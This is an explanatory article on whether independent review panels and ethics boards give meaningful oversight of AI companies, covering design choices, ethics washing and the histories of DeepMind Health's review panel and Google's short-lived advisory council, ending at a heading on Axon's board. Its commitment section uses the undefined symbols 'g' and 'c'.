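# Independent review panels for AI companies and whether they provide meaningful oversight

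## What is an independent review panel, and what is it meant to achieve?

An independent review panel is a standing group of people from outside a company who scrutinise its work and report on it. AI companies began to appoint such panels in the second half of the 2010s, as hospitals and police forces started using their products and those products began to affect what billions of people read each day. The members are mostly academics, lawyers, doctors or former officials who keep their main jobs and meet a few times a year. The panels have various names, such as ethics board or advisory council, and differ in their powers. Each has a remit, which is the list of matters it may examine. Most panels are advisory, so the company may ignore their conclusions. The best-known exception is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. It makes binding decisions, which the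 company has promised or is legally required to carry out.

People also use the phrase "independent oversight" for arrangements that involve no panel. On 29 September 2026, the White House released a voluntary accord on advanced AI. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed it and agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, audits and scrutiny by the board of directors. None of the layers described by Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO* is a standing panel of outsiders. Desai objects that the accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, meaning financial, career or personal ties that could bias a reviewer. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has a stake in strict rules for that industry.

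### Panels, directors, auditors and regulators

An independent review panel differs from related bodies in who appoints it, what information it can see, and what happens after it reaches its conclusions. Usually, the company picks at least the first members, who see public information and whatever else the company chooses to share. The panel reports its conclusions, and the company decides whether to act on them.

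A board of directors is the group of people legally responsible for directing a company. Shareholders normally elect them, and they can replace the chief executive. In principle they may see everything, but *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. A board can give a task such as reviewing safety to a small group of its own directors, called a board committee.

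An internal ethics team consists of employees chosen by managers. These employees find things out more easily than outsiders because they know whom to ask. They can also have influence. DeepMind's internal review committee, for example, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But managers can disband such a team whenever they like.

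In an audit, an outside body checks a company against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. The company usually hires the auditor, as it usually appoints a panel, but it hires the auditor for a defined job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits for the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and would base them on "deep, secure access to non-public information". A panel gets that kind of access only if the company grants it. Embedded assessors are employees of an outside organisation who work inside an AI company for a time to check its safety claims. In September 2026, more than 200 people signed an open letter, listed on Transluce's *Governance* page, that asked all frontier companies to admit embedded assessors.

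Unlike all of these, a regulator does not need the company's consent. A legislature creates it and gives it legal power to demand documents and impose penalties. A panel has to work by other means. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which outlines a new outside body for AI companies, says its power would be "not to stop, but to make going ahead without an answer visible".

### What a panel is for

Companies that move into a new field often lack people who know it. A software firm that starts selling to hospitals or police forces may employ hardly any doctors, or nobody who has studied policing, and a panel is a cheap way to get their advice. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, recall that social media companies came to depend on outside specialists for questions about privacy, terrorist content and false information on Covid. The value of the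 advice depends on who sits on the panel. OpenAI offers its products in more than 150 countries, yet all but one of the members of its mental health council live in North America.

Outsiders can also warn early of dangers that employees have stopped noticing or have reasons not to mention. Schuett and colleagues suggest that panel members could check the company's list of risks for gaps against a general taxonomy, or serve as a trusted contact for an engineer whose manager wants to release a model with a known flaw. The panel can only give early warning if it hears of a product before launch. In the Just Security essay *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board warns that a body that responds to individual cases after harm has occurred is too slow for AI.

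AI systems also affect people who did not choose them and are often not the customers, such as hospital patients and police suspects. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of ways of governing AI, rates the voluntary commitments of frontier companies as "failing" on this point, because affected people cannot contest a decision to release a model. A panel can give some of them a voice, but it is unclear how well a couple of dozen appointees can speak for everyone else. Meta's board has 21 members from all continents, and the founding member who wrote the Just Security essay still wants fewer lawyers on it, more young people and more of the workers who label data for AI.

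A separate aim is to assure the public, which requires the panel to publish its findings. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's tests themselves, and they have good reason to distrust firms that are "grading their own homework", as *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies that AI companies publish and concluded that, without consistent outside checks, nobody can easily tell whether the companies follow them. A panel with access to a company could report some of this missing information, which would help reassure readers if they believe the panel.

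The most ambitious aim is to check decisions that a company makes under commercial pressure. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take, which Schuett and colleagues cite as an example of such pressure. Other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most AI companies had documented nothing equivalent. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on the criterion of having an established board committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and no other company scored above 25%. The scores reflect only what the companies documented, so a high score doesn't show that a committee works well in practice.

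One panel will struggle to serve all these aims. Managers talk frankly to advisers who keep what they hear confidential, but the public learns nothing from those advisers. If the advisers are also expected to publish their findings or block a release, managers will probably tell them less.

### The commitment argument

A company that appoints a panel with real power gives up some control. The usual explanation of why this can still benefit the company starts from the fact that it knows how carefully it tests its models, while customers, recruits and legislators mostly do not. Careless companies can promise to be careful as easily as careful ones, so outsiders learn very little from the promise.

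A company can let outsiders block a release or publish criticism that the company cannot edit. A careless company would expect to suffer under that arrangement and would avoid it, so accepting it is some evidence that a company intends to be careful. The arrangement also limits what the company can do later, when it is tempted to be less careful. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) takes its title from the classic example of such a commitment, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks.

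A company that follows its interests will stay bound by a panel only while getting out of the arrangement would hurt it more than breaking its promise would benefit it. If managers can end the panel with an announcement, the harm is only some bad publicity. Carozza and Nossel recount that Elon Musk dissolved Twitter's existing advisory council two months after announcing a new content moderation body. The benefit of breaking the promise grows when a rival releases a stronger model or money runs short, which is when the public would most want the panel to hold. Outsiders can foresee this, so they get little reassurance from a panel that the company can end at will, even in years when the company leaves it alone.

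The same logic applies to written promises such as Anthropic's safety policy. In May 2025 the company revised the policy, a change some outside observers considered a weakening, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. According to the Just Security essay, Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. Its chief scientist said that "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In other words, competition had raised g, and the company faced only criticism for dropping the pledge.

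Much of the advice on designing panels is in effect advice on raising c. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, ask for irrevocable funding, fixed terms with removal only for cause, published reasons, and a duty on the company to respond in public. An irrevocable trust, a legal fund whose money the donor cannot take back, stops an annoyed company from cutting off the panel's funding. Protected terms stop the company from dismissing critical members. Schuett and colleagues add a contract that makes the panel's decisions binding, but the panel still cannot force the company to obey. The worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, and a rich company might decide to pay.

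Making a panel's decisions as binding as possible has drawbacks. The company would have to follow them even when the panel was wrong, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a panel with substantial powers would itself need an overseer. A panel with a weaker hold on the company can still be useful, because its members can resign and explain why, and the company can't close it without the press seeing.

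### Ethics washing

The rival explanation is that companies appoint panels for show, as a form of ethics washing. Ethics washing means using an ethics body or a set of principles to look responsible, or to fend off regulation, without changing conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner complained that companies and governments treated ethics as an "easy alternative to government regulation". He described a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, but avoided any responsibility for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

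The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Union's 52-member expert group on AI. When the EU published the group's guidelines in April 2019, he described them in *Ethics washing made in Europe* as a case of ethical white-washing. He told university leaders that month that companies cultivate ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, Times Higher Education reported.

*Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019) defines "ethics bluewashing", Floridi's preferred term, by analogy with greenwashing, as making misleading claims about the ethics of digital products, or taking superficial measures, in order to appear more ethical than one is. His examples include "advisory groups that may be powerless or insufficiently critical". Floridi had been a member of the external advisory council that Google had just closed. He says bluewashing lets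 a company distract its audience from whatever is going wrong, avoid changing its conduct, save money and earn goodwill. He treats "ethics lobbying", the use of self-regulation to delay or weaken necessary laws, as a separate malpractice. If all this is right, a company will prefer a panel that it can close at will, and will deliberately keep that power.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns critics not to trivialise ethics because companies misuse the word. Floridi defends self-regulation as a complement to law, for instance where no law yet exists. Even a company that wants a panel only for show has to recruit respected members, who have reputations to protect and can ask awkward questions, publish, or resign publicly. The company's motive is therefore only a partial guide to how independent the panel will be. Carozza and Nossel, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board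 and so have reason to think well of it, write that Meta created the board because it "wanted out of the hotseat" after scandals over elections and violence in Myanmar. Meta chose many of the first members itself, but the board now recruits its own, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Conversely, a panel founded in good faith can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of the company it oversees.

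We can infer little about a company's motives from when it launches a panel, because a firm in the middle of a scandal might want real restraint or might want cover. Its later conduct is better evidence. One sign is whether managers bring their plans to the panel before they decide. Axon, a supplier of tasers to police forces, announced taser-equipped drones for schools without first consulting its ethics board. Spending is another sign, since by Floridi's account bluewashing costs a fraction of what it would take to fix the problem. So is telling legislators that the panel makes a law unnecessary, which is the practice Wagner complained of. The best test is how the company responds when its panel openly criticises something profitable. It may change course at its own expense, answer in public, or get rid of the panel. A panel that never disagrees is hard to judge, because the company may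 be behaving well.

### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues break the design of a panel into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They use the term "ethics board", which also covers internal bodies of employees. Those are not independent review panels but make a useful comparison. They draw on other research and a handful of real boards but do not measure which designs reduce risk, so the drawbacks they name are reasoned expectations. They see such a board as an extra "layer of defense" that mostly supports or duplicates what other parts of a company already do.

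The three researchers list six possible responsibilities for a panel. It could advise the board of directors, but it cannot make directors listen if they care mainly about profit. It could oversee the release of models and research, which is the decisive moment for many risks, though this takes expertise, money and preferably the power to make binding decisions. It could help with risk assessments, but the company's own teams may then grow careless because they believe someone else is checking. Reviewing the company's overall risk management takes more time than part-time members have, and adds little if the company has a good internal audit department. Interpreting the company's ethics principles is worthwhile only if those principles influence what the company does. The researchers find acting as a contact for whistleblowers very promising, but warn that a panel could easily make matters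 worse.

A panel can be a separate legal entity under contract with the company, or it can sit inside the company. An outside panel can bind the company, speak more freely and perhaps serve several companies. But it takes longer to learn how the company works, and few companies will agree to one, because it limits them. An internal panel gets information more easily, but its members have less protection if they give unwelcome advice. Meta chose an elaborate version of the outside structure for its Oversight Board. Meta funds a trust and appoints the trustees, the trust funds a limited liability company, and the limited liability company contracts with the board's members.

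A panel can fail before it starts work if its members are poorly chosen. Google appointed two controversial people to its eight-member council, and petitions by its own employees to remove them contributed to the council's collapse. A committee set up to choose the members may do so more carefully than busy directors would. If the company also chooses later members, it can steer the panel over time, which is an argument for letting the panel fill its own vacancies. A large panel can take more cases and include a wider range of people, but it is harder to recruit and slower to agree. A single conflict of interest matters more on a small panel. Pay varies with the workload. Axon gave its members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, with two official meetings a year. Meta's board members reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work, which buys much more of their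 attention but also gives them a large income to lose.

A panel's decision-making rules cover how it votes and whether its decisions are binding. A panel that needs a very large majority or a very high quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part in a vote) will tend to do nothing, and one that can meet only at the company's request will miss emergencies. Binding decisions make a panel more effective and a more credible commitment, but companies resist them, and the law may limit how much power a company can transfer. One compromise is to let the directors override the panel if they reach the same voting majority. A purely advisory panel has to rely on publicity, resignations, and pressure from employees or shareholders.

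A panel's resources include money, information and outside help. Budgets run from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars, and Schuett and colleagues put the annual budget of Meta's Oversight Board at $20 million. Direct funding gives the company leverage over the panel, so Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect route, such as a trust that the company funds several years ahead. Information from the company is convenient, but managers can delay it, slant it or bury the important part in a long document. Members who make their own inquiries get a less biased picture but spend far more time on it. Hiring specialists helps with technical questions, but it is expensive and may only repeat work the company has already commissioned.

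### The bodies in outline

The bodies in the table made these choices very differently. Two are not strictly panels. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders whose main power is to appoint directors. Meta's Oversight Board was still active on 1 October 2026, the date of its open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*.

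| Body | Dates | Powers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's review panel | 2016–2018 | Advisory, with published reports | Ended |
| Google's external advisory council | March–April 2019 | Advisory | Ended about a week after its announcement |
| Axon's AI ethics board | 2018–2022 | Advisory, with published reports | Ended; Axon announced a new advisory council in late 2022 |
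| Meta's Oversight Board | Since 2019 | Binding on individual posts, advisory on policy | Active |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Since 2024 | Can delay the release of a model | Active |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Since 2023 | Appoints directors | Active; its appointees hold a majority of the board of directors |

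## What did the DeepMind Health panel do, and why did it end?

DeepMind Health's review panel is the oldest body in the table above. It published two annual reports, and the company answered both in writing, so outsiders can trace what happened to most of its early recommendations. The panel had its own budget, wide access and freedom to publish, but it could not block anything the company did. DeepMind decided to wind it up in November 2018, when it announced that the health unit would move to Google.

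### The Royal Free case

DeepMind is a London AI company that Google bought in 2014. It later became a separate company from Google under their parent group, Alphabet. In July 2015 it began working with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, after doctors there approached it about getting earlier warning of acute kidney injury, or sudden damage to the kidneys. The condition affects 13–18% of people admitted to hospital and causes no symptoms at first, according to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). A blood test can reveal it, but hours or days may pass before a busy doctor looks up the result. DeepMind built an app called Streams that sends an alert to the doctor's phone. The app used a standard NHS formula to generate the alerts and did not use AI.

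In October and November 2015 the trust sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that the company could test the app. The trust's contract at the time was with Google UK Ltd. New Scientist revealed the scale of the transfer in April 2016, and that November the trust signed a more detailed contract with DeepMind itself.

On 3 July 2017 the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in a test, and they "would not have reasonably expected" it. The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000, but instead asked it to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess the privacy risks and commission an outside audit.

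The ruling was against the trust alone. UK law distinguishes a data controller, which decides what happens to personal data, from a data processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. DeepMind maintained that it was only a processor. On the day of the ruling, DeepMind (2017) still admitted mistakes, writing that it "didn't do enough to make patients and the public aware of our work".

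### How the panel worked

DeepMind announced the panel in February 2016, together with the health unit. Research Professional News later described the panel as a response to concerns about the Royal Free project, but DeepMind wrote that it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The dates don't fully support either version. The announcement came only two months before the New Scientist story, and Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel* puts the request to the members in June 2016, two months after the story. DeepMind had held the records since autumn 2015, so the panel could examine the transfer only after it had happened.

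Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose all nine panel members. He wrote that he wanted people "who could be angry and critical", and none had worked with him before. The members elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair. The others included the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge. The panel met four times a year, and its members at first worked without pay, which they regarded as a sign of independence. Some lost money by taking part.

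DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and the company agreed to cover the difference. Members signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, although Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers "took a little more convincing". They could talk freely to the press. They read the company's contracts without redactions and saw letters between the trust, DeepMind and the regulators. They could see everything except confidential patient data. Their only duty was to publish a report each year, and the company had no say in its contents.

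The panel's part-time members could not inspect software or settle legal questions themselves, so they hired specialists. They asked three security firms for quotes and chose First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks on the work and entered the data centre. The analysts found eleven weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published their reports. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies*, his later account of the panel, Huppert recalls that when he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would accept a similar check, it said it did not need one because it knew its software was secure.

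The panel asked the royal colleges, the professional bodies of British doctors, to recommend specialists who could assess medical value. These specialists reviewed Streams and two research projects that, unlike Streams, used AI, one on eye scans and one on planning radiotherapy. A consultancy called Hu-Tech tested how easily staff could use Streams and found, among other things, that the touchscreen did not respond to surgical gloves. Simon Denegri, who led public involvement at the UK's health research funder, reviewed DeepMind's work with patients. The panel also commissioned a legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve. The panel chose each expert and wrote the brief, and DeepMind paid for the work.

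### The 2017 report

The panel called the use of the Royal Free's records the most important question before it. Wainman thought that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, and he found no evidence that it had breached its contracts or patients' confidence. The panel therefore treated any breach of data protection law as a matter for the trust and declined to comment further, but it criticised the original contract as unclear. Wainman also thought that DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its other data, though he saw no sign that DeepMind intended this.

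Privacy campaigners were scathing about the panel. Phil Booth of medConfidential, which had complained to regulators about the project, said the panel had avoided criticising DeepMind by not looking at what it had done wrong. He pointed to a letter from the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on patient confidentiality. She had told the hospital in December 2016 that the transfer had no proper legal basis. The panel had seen her correspondence but said it did not want to prejudice the regulator's investigation, which it had expected to end sooner.

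Booth identified a real gap in the panel's review, though he overstated his case, since the panel had criticised the contract and published an outside lawyer's complaint about the company. Huppert wrote in the foreword that "'Good enough' is not good enough" for a company so close to Google, and that DeepMind Health should meet a higher standard than others. But on the transfer, the panel considered only what the law required. It could have asked whether a careful company should have accepted five years of records on 1.6 million people before anyone had told them, even if the contract allowed it.

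The panel had also not asked DeepMind how its plans for the Royal Free had changed. Huppert told journalists that, as he interpreted the facts, DeepMind had first planned to use AI on NHS data and had stepped back when it found the data in poor shape. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* asked how the panel knew this, and Burbidge replied that the members had not discussed the change with DeepMind. DeepMind also had to correct her statement at the briefing that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. The company's original plans mattered because they bore on why it had wanted so much data. That question was still unsettled in 2017, though in 2019 the regulator accepted that safe testing had required large volumes of data.

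Part of the difficulty was that none of the panel's nine members specialised in data protection, the subject of the scandal. Jon Baines, who chaired a national association of data protection officers, generally approved of the findings but told Quartz that DeepMind should appoint such a specialist. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society was more positive. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, he commended the panel's access, budget and freedom from non-disclosure agreements and urged other companies to copy them.

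DeepMind replied point by point in *Independent Reviewers* (2017) and accepted most of the recommendations. The panel checked on progress in its second annual report (2018). The table lists the main recommendations.

| Recommendation, July 2017 | DeepMind's reply | Position in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond positively to the regulator's findings | Admitted that it should have involved patients much earlier | Done. It helped the trust meet its undertakings and hired a specialist in handling NHS data |
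| Publish all future public-sector contracts | Agreed for all NHS contracts | Done for the new contracts with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil |
| Fix the security weaknesses | Agreed | Done to the panel's satisfaction, though DeepMind still listed some fixes as planned |
| Consult the royal colleges early | Had already met many of them, after earlier comments from the panel | Done |
| Urgently write a strategy for engaging the public | Agreed, and promised events and a better website | Partly done. Activity had grown, but there was no coherent plan |
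| Study the effects on staff monitoring, lawsuits and workforce needs | Said that Streams was no different from existing hospital software | Largely declined. DeepMind said that it had not designed Streams for managing staff |
| Consider infection risks from phones on wards | Said that its instructions to staff already covered this | Left to the hospitals' infection control teams |
| Pay the members and give them staggered three-year terms | Agreed | Pay settled, but with shorter terms than the panel wanted |

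DeepMind acted most on the panel's recommendations when a change was easy or already under way. For example, it had published its existing NHS contracts before the panel reported, so following the recommendation meant making that practice a policy. The biggest change was in public engagement, where the panel saw a "radical transformation" within a year. DeepMind had set up a patient user group, held a summit with patients and the public, and drafted a set of values with them. But this engagement still lacked a proper explanation of DeepMind's relationship with Google, which the panel wrote was as conspicuously absent as it had been a year earlier.

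### The 2018 report and the question of Google

In its second year the panel tried to anticipate problems by drawing up twelve principles for any company working in health technology. They covered matters such as privacy, competition, reasonable profit and staff who raise concerns, and the panel deliberately set a higher standard than the law. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against the principles each year, and wrote a self-assessment on each one. The panel published these without scoring them, so the first round mostly recorded DeepMind's own view of itself.

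In the sharpest part of its report, the panel asked how DeepMind Health, which was charging hospitals little, would eventually make money. The panel had seen no sign that the company wanted to sell data or use it for advertising, and the contracts restricted both. DeepMind might instead plan to earn its profits abroad, or Alphabet might value the unit for its reputation or as a way to sell Google's cloud storage. The members had discussed the business model with DeepMind in detail and learned that some of it was still undecided. They urged the company to publish its plans before people assumed the worst.

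The panel also examined DeepMind's promise to patients, made on its website, that their data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". A new research project on breast cancer screening was going to use a Google cloud service, and some readers might think that this already broke the promise. The panel regarded Google's cloud as secure and did not object to its use, but complained that nobody could tell what "connected" meant.

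A harder problem was the commitment problem described earlier: DeepMind Health had promised more than the law required, but Alphabet could order it to do otherwise, or a new chief executive could change course. The panel asked, "Could this all be ended?" It recommended that DeepMind Health entrench its separation from Alphabet and look for ways to make its public commitments last through a change of leadership or owner. The panel was also a voluntary commitment that Alphabet could end.

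King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, replied on the company's behalf. Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon, led the unit. His answers to the main recommendations were uneven:

- **A public business model.** DeepMind was still developing one and would share its ideas "once they're further ahead". It hoped to tie part of its fees to the benefits that hospitals saw.
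- **Clear limits on what data could go to the rest of Alphabet.** King said that the hospitals controlled the data and that DeepMind would keep publishing the contracts, but he did not list what could move.
- **Commitments that would survive a change of leadership or owner.** King did not address this.
- **Wider testing with users.** DeepMind would enlarge its groups of clinicians and patients.
- **A more diverse patient group, and an end to paying its members in shop vouchers.** DeepMind committed itself to dealing with the problems of diversity and access.

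The panel never published a third report, so there is no record like the 2017 table of what became of these promises.

The panel was again quick to offer reassurance about the Royal Free. The trust had commissioned the law firm Linklaters to carry out the audit that the ICO required, and Linklaters concluded that the trust's current use of Streams was lawful. The result arrived after the panel's report had gone to press, but the panel made a late addition noting that Linklaters agreed with the panel's own legal advice. By August, the ICO (2018) was asking the National Data Guardian for her view on how the audit had treated the duty of confidence, the common-law rule that protects what patients tell their doctors. The auditors had asked what would trouble a clinician's conscience and had given less weight to what patients would expect. In its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019*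 (2019), the ICO called this approach inconsistent with accepted thinking, although it was by then satisfied that the trust complied with data protection law. The ICO was criticising the audit rather than Wainman's opinion, but its criticism suggests that the panel should have waited before citing the audit as support.

The panel's own terms changed in the same year. Members could now receive £6,157 a year, the rate for an NHS non-executive director, if they attended at least three of the four meetings. The panel had asked for three-year terms and DeepMind had said it agreed, but members got one-year appointments that could run to three years or more. The chair and a company representative would nominate new members, and DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. The rules did not provide for open applications, which Shah had suggested. In its first year the panel had been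 free to speak "however and whenever we wish", but DeepMind now asked for at least five working days' notice of anything the panel meant to publish outside its annual report. This short notice gave the company a chance to reply without letting it change the text. The panel accepted all of these changes and took on three new members, one of them a senior barrister.

### The move to Google

On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018) that the Streams team would join Google. They wanted to turn Streams into an AI-powered assistant "for nurses and doctors everywhere", and they expected Google's scale and its newly hired head of health, David Feinberg, to help. The team would stay in London under King, and DeepMind would keep its medical research. The announcement did not mention the panel.

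In a Financial Times report that BIIA reposted, a company spokesperson described the panel as "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and said it was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future" because the unit would now be part of a global effort.

Critics focused on patient data. *Google 'betrays patient trust' with DeepMind Health move* (Hern, 2018) reported their charge that Google had broken DeepMind's pledge. Suleyman had put that pledge even more strongly in 2016, saying that "at no stage" would patient data be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Julia Powles, a legal scholar at New York University, told the Financial Times that the promise had always been meaningless "without a contractual back-up". *Google's foray into health records* (BenefitsPRO, 2018) quotes King's answer that the contracts could not move to Google without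 the hospitals' consent. Huppert, by then the panel's former chair, said he was confident that the data would stay under the hospitals' strict control.

Whether Google broke the promise depends on how one reads it. None of these critics produced evidence that Google had used hospital records for advertising or linked them to people's accounts, and the contracts forbade both. But Suleyman's wording also covered Google's products and services, and Streams was about to become a Google product, so on that reading the move broke the promise. The panel had warned about this ambiguity in June, and DeepMind had not cleared it up.

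The hospitals had a real choice about the transfer. DeepMind (2019) wrote in September 2019, when the transfer was complete, that it had given its partners time to ask questions and decide. According to IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018), Yeovil District Hospital was the only one to decline, saying it did not need Streams at the time. The regulator told the remaining hospitals to put proper legal documents in place and to monitor Google through measures such as audits. Patients had no comparable choice, and they had lost the only body that regularly published findings about the company on their behalf.

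### Reorganisation or disagreement?

On 15 April 2019, the Wall Street Journal gave a different account of the ending, reporting that disagreements about the panel's effectiveness had "dogged" it. Google had closed its external advisory council earlier that month. According to Engadget's summary of the story, *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, members had questioned how much information they received, how much power their recommendations had, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Google had discussed restructuring the panel in 2018 but dropped the idea. The Journal added the disputes to what the Financial Times had reported five months earlier, which already included the closure, though some readers took that as new.

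The company's explanation fits the timing, since the panel existed to review DeepMind Health and ended when DeepMind Health did. Huppert, who is open about the panel's failures, gives the same cause. DeepMind also appears not to have been planning to close the panel in the first half of 2018. It had just agreed to pay the members, helped to recruit three new ones and accepted an annual assessment against twelve principles, which it would have had little reason to do if it meant to shut the panel down within months.

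The same explanation does not account for why Google didn't replace the panel. The Streams team stayed in London under the same manager and continued to serve NHS hospitals, so a British panel would have had much the same work to do. If Google wanted reviewers who knew other countries' health systems, as it reasonably might have, it could have added them. The panel had written in June that its principles were "not UK exclusive". By Huppert's account, neither DeepMind nor Google Health has used an equivalent approach since the panel ended.

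The reported disputes help fill this gap, and earlier documents contain some evidence of two of the three. DeepMind's independence from Google was the main subject of the panel's 2018 report. Huppert confirms that there were limits on information, which he blames on the panel's own terms. The documents contain less about the panel's powers. The panel was advisory from the start, and it did not ask for more authority over the company in either annual report. The Journal's account of the members' views is also second-hand, and Huppert describes no quarrel.

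No published document supports the suspicion that Google closed the panel because it had asked awkward questions about Google, though the sequence of events is consistent with it. The panel's criticism was polite, DeepMind thanked the panel, and Google had plausible commercial reasons to move a small health unit into a larger one.

Both accounts are probably partly right. The reorganisation removed the unit that the panel reviewed, and Google then had to decide whether to replace the panel. If it really was discussing a restructured panel during 2018, it knew this was an option. Disagreements over access and independence would have made that option less attractive to managers who were already handling a merger. In 2017 the panel had thanked DeepMind for assurances that its funding would be "an ongoing commitment". Those assurances held for sixteen months, and the panel had no way to resist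 its closure.

### What the insiders learned

Engadget also reported that the panel would publish a final report on the lessons it had learned, but none appears to have come out. The closest substitute is Huppert's undated essay, which gives one member's view and contains at least one small error, because he remembers ten principles and the panel published twelve.

Huppert calls the result "a mixed bag". He credits the panel with several improvements at DeepMind Health and writes that its reviews transformed the company's approach to clinical evidence and public involvement. He says some of this continued after the reorganisation. The 2018 report supports his claim about public involvement but is more cautious about clinical evidence, because the formal evaluations of Streams and the other early projects had still not appeared.

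He thinks the panel failed to show the public that DeepMind Health deserved trust. Journalists had grown used to sanitised reports, so they read the panel's modest criticisms as hints that it was hiding something worse. The panel was also too little known and too short-lived for people to get used to its work. He concedes that the public had no particular reason to accept nine people, all picked by the company's co-founder, as its representatives.

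His most useful observation is about the panel's freedom from non-disclosure agreements, which its admirers had praised. Members had the right to hear about anything inside DeepMind Health, but not about plans at Alphabet or some dealings with other organisations, because anyone who received that information had to sign a confidentiality agreement. The panel could therefore publish whatever it knew about the unit, but it was not told about the decisions that would settle the unit's future. If members had signed such an agreement, they might have learned of the transfer in time to argue against it in private, but they could not have warned the patients.

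## Why do other panels get dissolved or lose their members?

DeepMind Health's panel ended after two years, when the company was reorganised. Google closed an external advisory council nine days after announcing it. Nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned together. Google also reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, but neither company has said who sat on it or what became of it.

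### Google's external advisory council

Google published AI principles in June 2018. At a San Francisco conference on 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, who ran its global affairs, announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The council was to advise on hard cases that arose under the principles. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), the company hoped the council would help it handle the ethics of AI "without press scandals, employee protests, or legal trouble".

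The council's remit was vague, and Google named the members before settling what they would do. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples of what the council would consider, and said that it would provide "diverse perspectives". Members would serve for 2019 and meet four times from April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. In the post, Walker did not promise them internal documents, a report of their own or a reply to their advice. Pujari (2019) reported that Walker told the conference Google would sit down with the members and "see what agenda they want to set".

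Five of the eight council members were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company working on automation for energy and defence; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. None of the biographies Google (2019) released mentions a civil rights organisation, although facial recognition was one of the two example topics for the council.

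James's appointment caused the most trouble. The Heritage Foundation had long campaigned against LGBT rights, according to Engadget's *Advanced Technology External Advisory Council*, and Google employees petitioned the company to remove James. Gibbens's background in military drones was also sensitive because Google staff had protested the year before against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense.

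On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's post saying that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and that the company was ending the council and "going back to the drawing board". The council had apparently not met. In the note, Google did not mention James or the petition and promised only "different ways of getting outside opinions".

A council meant to bring diverse perspectives could reasonably include a conservative such as James. But Google had picked all eight members itself and announced the full list with no procedure for handling an objection to one of them. It could remove James and offend conservatives, or keep her and fight its own staff. Google avoided that choice by closing the council, and it lost little by doing so because the council had not yet done any work that outsiders might have defended.

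### Axon's board and face recognition

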